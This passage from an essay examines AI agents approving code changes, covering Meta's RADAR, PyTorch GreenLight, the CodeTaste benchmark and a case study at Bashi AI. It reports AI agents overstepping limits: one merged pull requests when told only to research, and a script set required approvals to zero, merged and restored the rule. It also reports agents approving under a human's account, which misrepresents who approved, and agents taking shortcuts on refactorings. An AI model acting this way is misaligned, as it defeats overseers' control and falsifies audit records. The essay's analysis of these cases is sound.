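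Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A fairer test would send a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. The researchers also loosened the risk limit, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and report that safety didn't suffer. But their incident and revert rates combine all 535,290 changes, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the limit was loosened.

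The scheme is still a good model for letting people approve a mechanical transformation once, instead of reading thousands of nearly identical results, and for withdrawing automatic approval from instructions that have caused trouble. It is weaker where it asks an AI reviewer whether a refactoring changes behavior, because a differential test could often check that directly.

### PyTorch and the idea of a reviewed verifier

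PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI systems, has adopted a version of this scheme called GreenLight. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve changes submitted by PyTorch's maintainers.

Under the plan that PyTorch (2026) published in May, only maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files may use automatic approval, because it depends on trusting the author. It is meant to save time on changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. An outside contributor's change still needs a human reviewer, even if the code is identical to a maintainer's.

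The same document rules out unreviewed AI code in PyTorch's main repository, but it leaves room for one exception. The maintainers would consider accepting code that nobody has read if it comes with a verifier that people have reviewed. They have no example yet, but the bill splitter shows how this could work:

```python
def checked_split(total, n):
    shares = split(total, n)
    if len(shares) != n or sum(shares) != total:
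        raise ValueError("Shares do not match the total")
    return shares
```

A person needs to read only these five lines, not `split`. The verifier runs on every real bill, so even on an input that nobody thought to test, the faulty version would stop with an error instead of paying out too much. An `assert` would be a poor choice here because Python can be set to skip assertions, which would repeat Bun's mistake. The verifier would still accept [100, 0, 0], though, so its reviewers have to decide whether its rules are strict enough.

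Other companies have gone further with less published evidence. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository at the web company Vercel that receives over 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges more than half of them, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a pilot of just over 100 changes with no reverts. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a revert rate of almost 3%, so the pilot is encouraging but not much evidence of safety.

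### When preserved behavior is not enough

A change can pass every behavior check and still not be worth merging, as when an agent returns the code untouched.

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, designed a test that gives no credit for this. They collected 100 large refactorings that human developers had made in open-source projects, with an average of about 92 files changed in each. For every task, they wrote rules that search the code for patterns that the refactoring should remove or introduce. An agent's score is

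> score = P × F,

where P is 1 if the project's tests show no major regression and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of the rules that the new code satisfies. The original code has a P of 1, but its F is 0 because none of the old patterns have gone and none of the new ones have appeared. Its score is therefore 0. A perfect restructuring that breaks the tests also scores 0.

The best agent, using GPT-5.2, scored 69.6% on average when given detailed instructions, but only 7.9% when given a short description of the area to improve. In some cases, an agent corrected a misspelled class name but ignored the larger problem. In others, it added a compatibility layer for old code to avoid updating hundreds of references.

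The low score partly reflects a strict standard, since a refactoring can be good without matching what the original developers did. Newer models would probably score higher. But the gap between the two results suggests that a person should choose the restructuring, and automated checks should confirm that it happened and that behavior didn't change. The checks are necessary even with good instructions, because GPT-5.2's changes passed the tests on only 76 of the 100 tasks.

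A person can choose a change without writing out every detail. When GPT-5.2 made a plan before starting, its score rose to 15.1%. When it made several plans and a model that knew the original refactoring selected the closest one, the score was 20.6%. A person wouldn't have the original refactoring as a guide, but could still compare a few short plans much faster than they could read 92 changed files.

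Developers also lose a chance to build shared understanding when nobody discusses the code. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2025), a post by a PyTorch developer, treats review as a way for people to agree with one another. Without that discussion, a series of harmless refactorings could take a project in a direction that nobody chose. Adams and colleagues judge that automatic approval has so far caused little loss of shared knowledge at Meta, because the changes involved are unlike those people usually review. They warn that this could change as RADAR covers more code.

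### How reliable are human readers?

Some people object that this caution holds machines to a standard that human reviewers don't meet. The objection is worth taking seriously, because SciPy's developers merged the change that made entropy calculations wrong for whole numbers, and an automated tool found the error afterwards. Experts at Meta also examined the serious incidents in the RADAR study and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, although the finding is worded unclearly.

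Review may also be getting less thorough. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so a wider change in software development is a better explanation than the agents. The cause matters less when choosing between a human reader and an automated check, because either way an approval today may reflect less careful reading than it did a few years ago.

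Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, asked two engineers at the London startup Bashi AI how they review code written by agents. One usually read much of each change but not every line, and relied on AI agents for the detailed reading. Both said their reviews had been most useful when they tested the code against something outside the change, such as real data or boundary values. Reading the code alone had added little. In one case, an engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated run had passed.

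This is weak evidence about reviewers in general, because there were only two and Manji managed them. But it suggests that some of reviewers' time would be better spent running experiments than reading code. A reviewer who tries a refund of 100 cents will find the fault in `split` at once, even without understanding Python's rounding rules.

But the objection doesn't show that checks can replace readers. Research that Manji cites associates wider and more active review with better software, and readers look for more than regressions. A team needs to know r, the chance that its own readers would catch a regression that its check misses. It could estimate r by putting past regressions that the check missed into practice changes and asking willing reviewers to look for faults.

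### Who is responsible for an unread change?

Until recently, an approval at least meant that a person had accepted responsibility. GitHub stated in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers would always make the final decision to merge. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, approve pull requests, although this is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

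When an AI tool approves a change under its own name, everyone can see that it did. The records were less clear at Bashi AI, which builds loan-analysis software and wanted to show auditors that a second person had approved every change. From October 3, 2026, its system blocked any merge into the main version unless someone other than the author had approved it and the tests had passed. Excluding automatic updates to outside libraries, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met both conditions.

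Manji, the company's technical lead, then compared these approvals with records of what the AI agents had done. For 71 of the 263 merges, or 27%, the only valid approval had come from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. For these, the official record showed one person checking another's code, but an agent may have written the code and another agent approved it.

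Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. So nobody can now establish who made the decisions behind the 71 approvals. For an auditor or a customer who has lost money, that is as serious a problem as nobody having made them.

Most of the agents' approval commands ran a script that submitted an approval only if every test had passed. Such an approval may add nothing to the test results, but it looks like an independent safeguard. Anyone who counted both would overestimate how carefully the company had examined the change.

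Written instructions didn't reliably prevent agents from exceeding their role. In August, an agent told only to do research and report back merged two pull requests. Agents working through Manji's account could also change the rules for merging. In late September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the rule ten seconds later.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals wherever the rules require human judgment. A separate account isn't enough, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The approval rule therefore has to name the people whose approvals count, and only people should be able to change it. Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals* describes setting such rules in a repository file, which specifies how many people must approve changes to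 each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts.

If no person reads a change, the record should say so. PyTorch's policy is that unreviewed code still needs an owner, who answers for it and reviews its overall design. For the restaurant, a truthful record might look like this:

```text
Change: tidy split without changing its results
Evidence: 10,000 random calls and all recorded refunds match
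Human reader: none
Permitted by: the rule for refactorings, approved by the payments manager
If refunds go wrong: the payments manager restores the previous version
```

The payments manager has never seen this version of `split`, but did decide that changes of this kind could merge without a human reader. The manager can reasonably answer only for that decision, and the record makes it possible to examine whether the rule was good.
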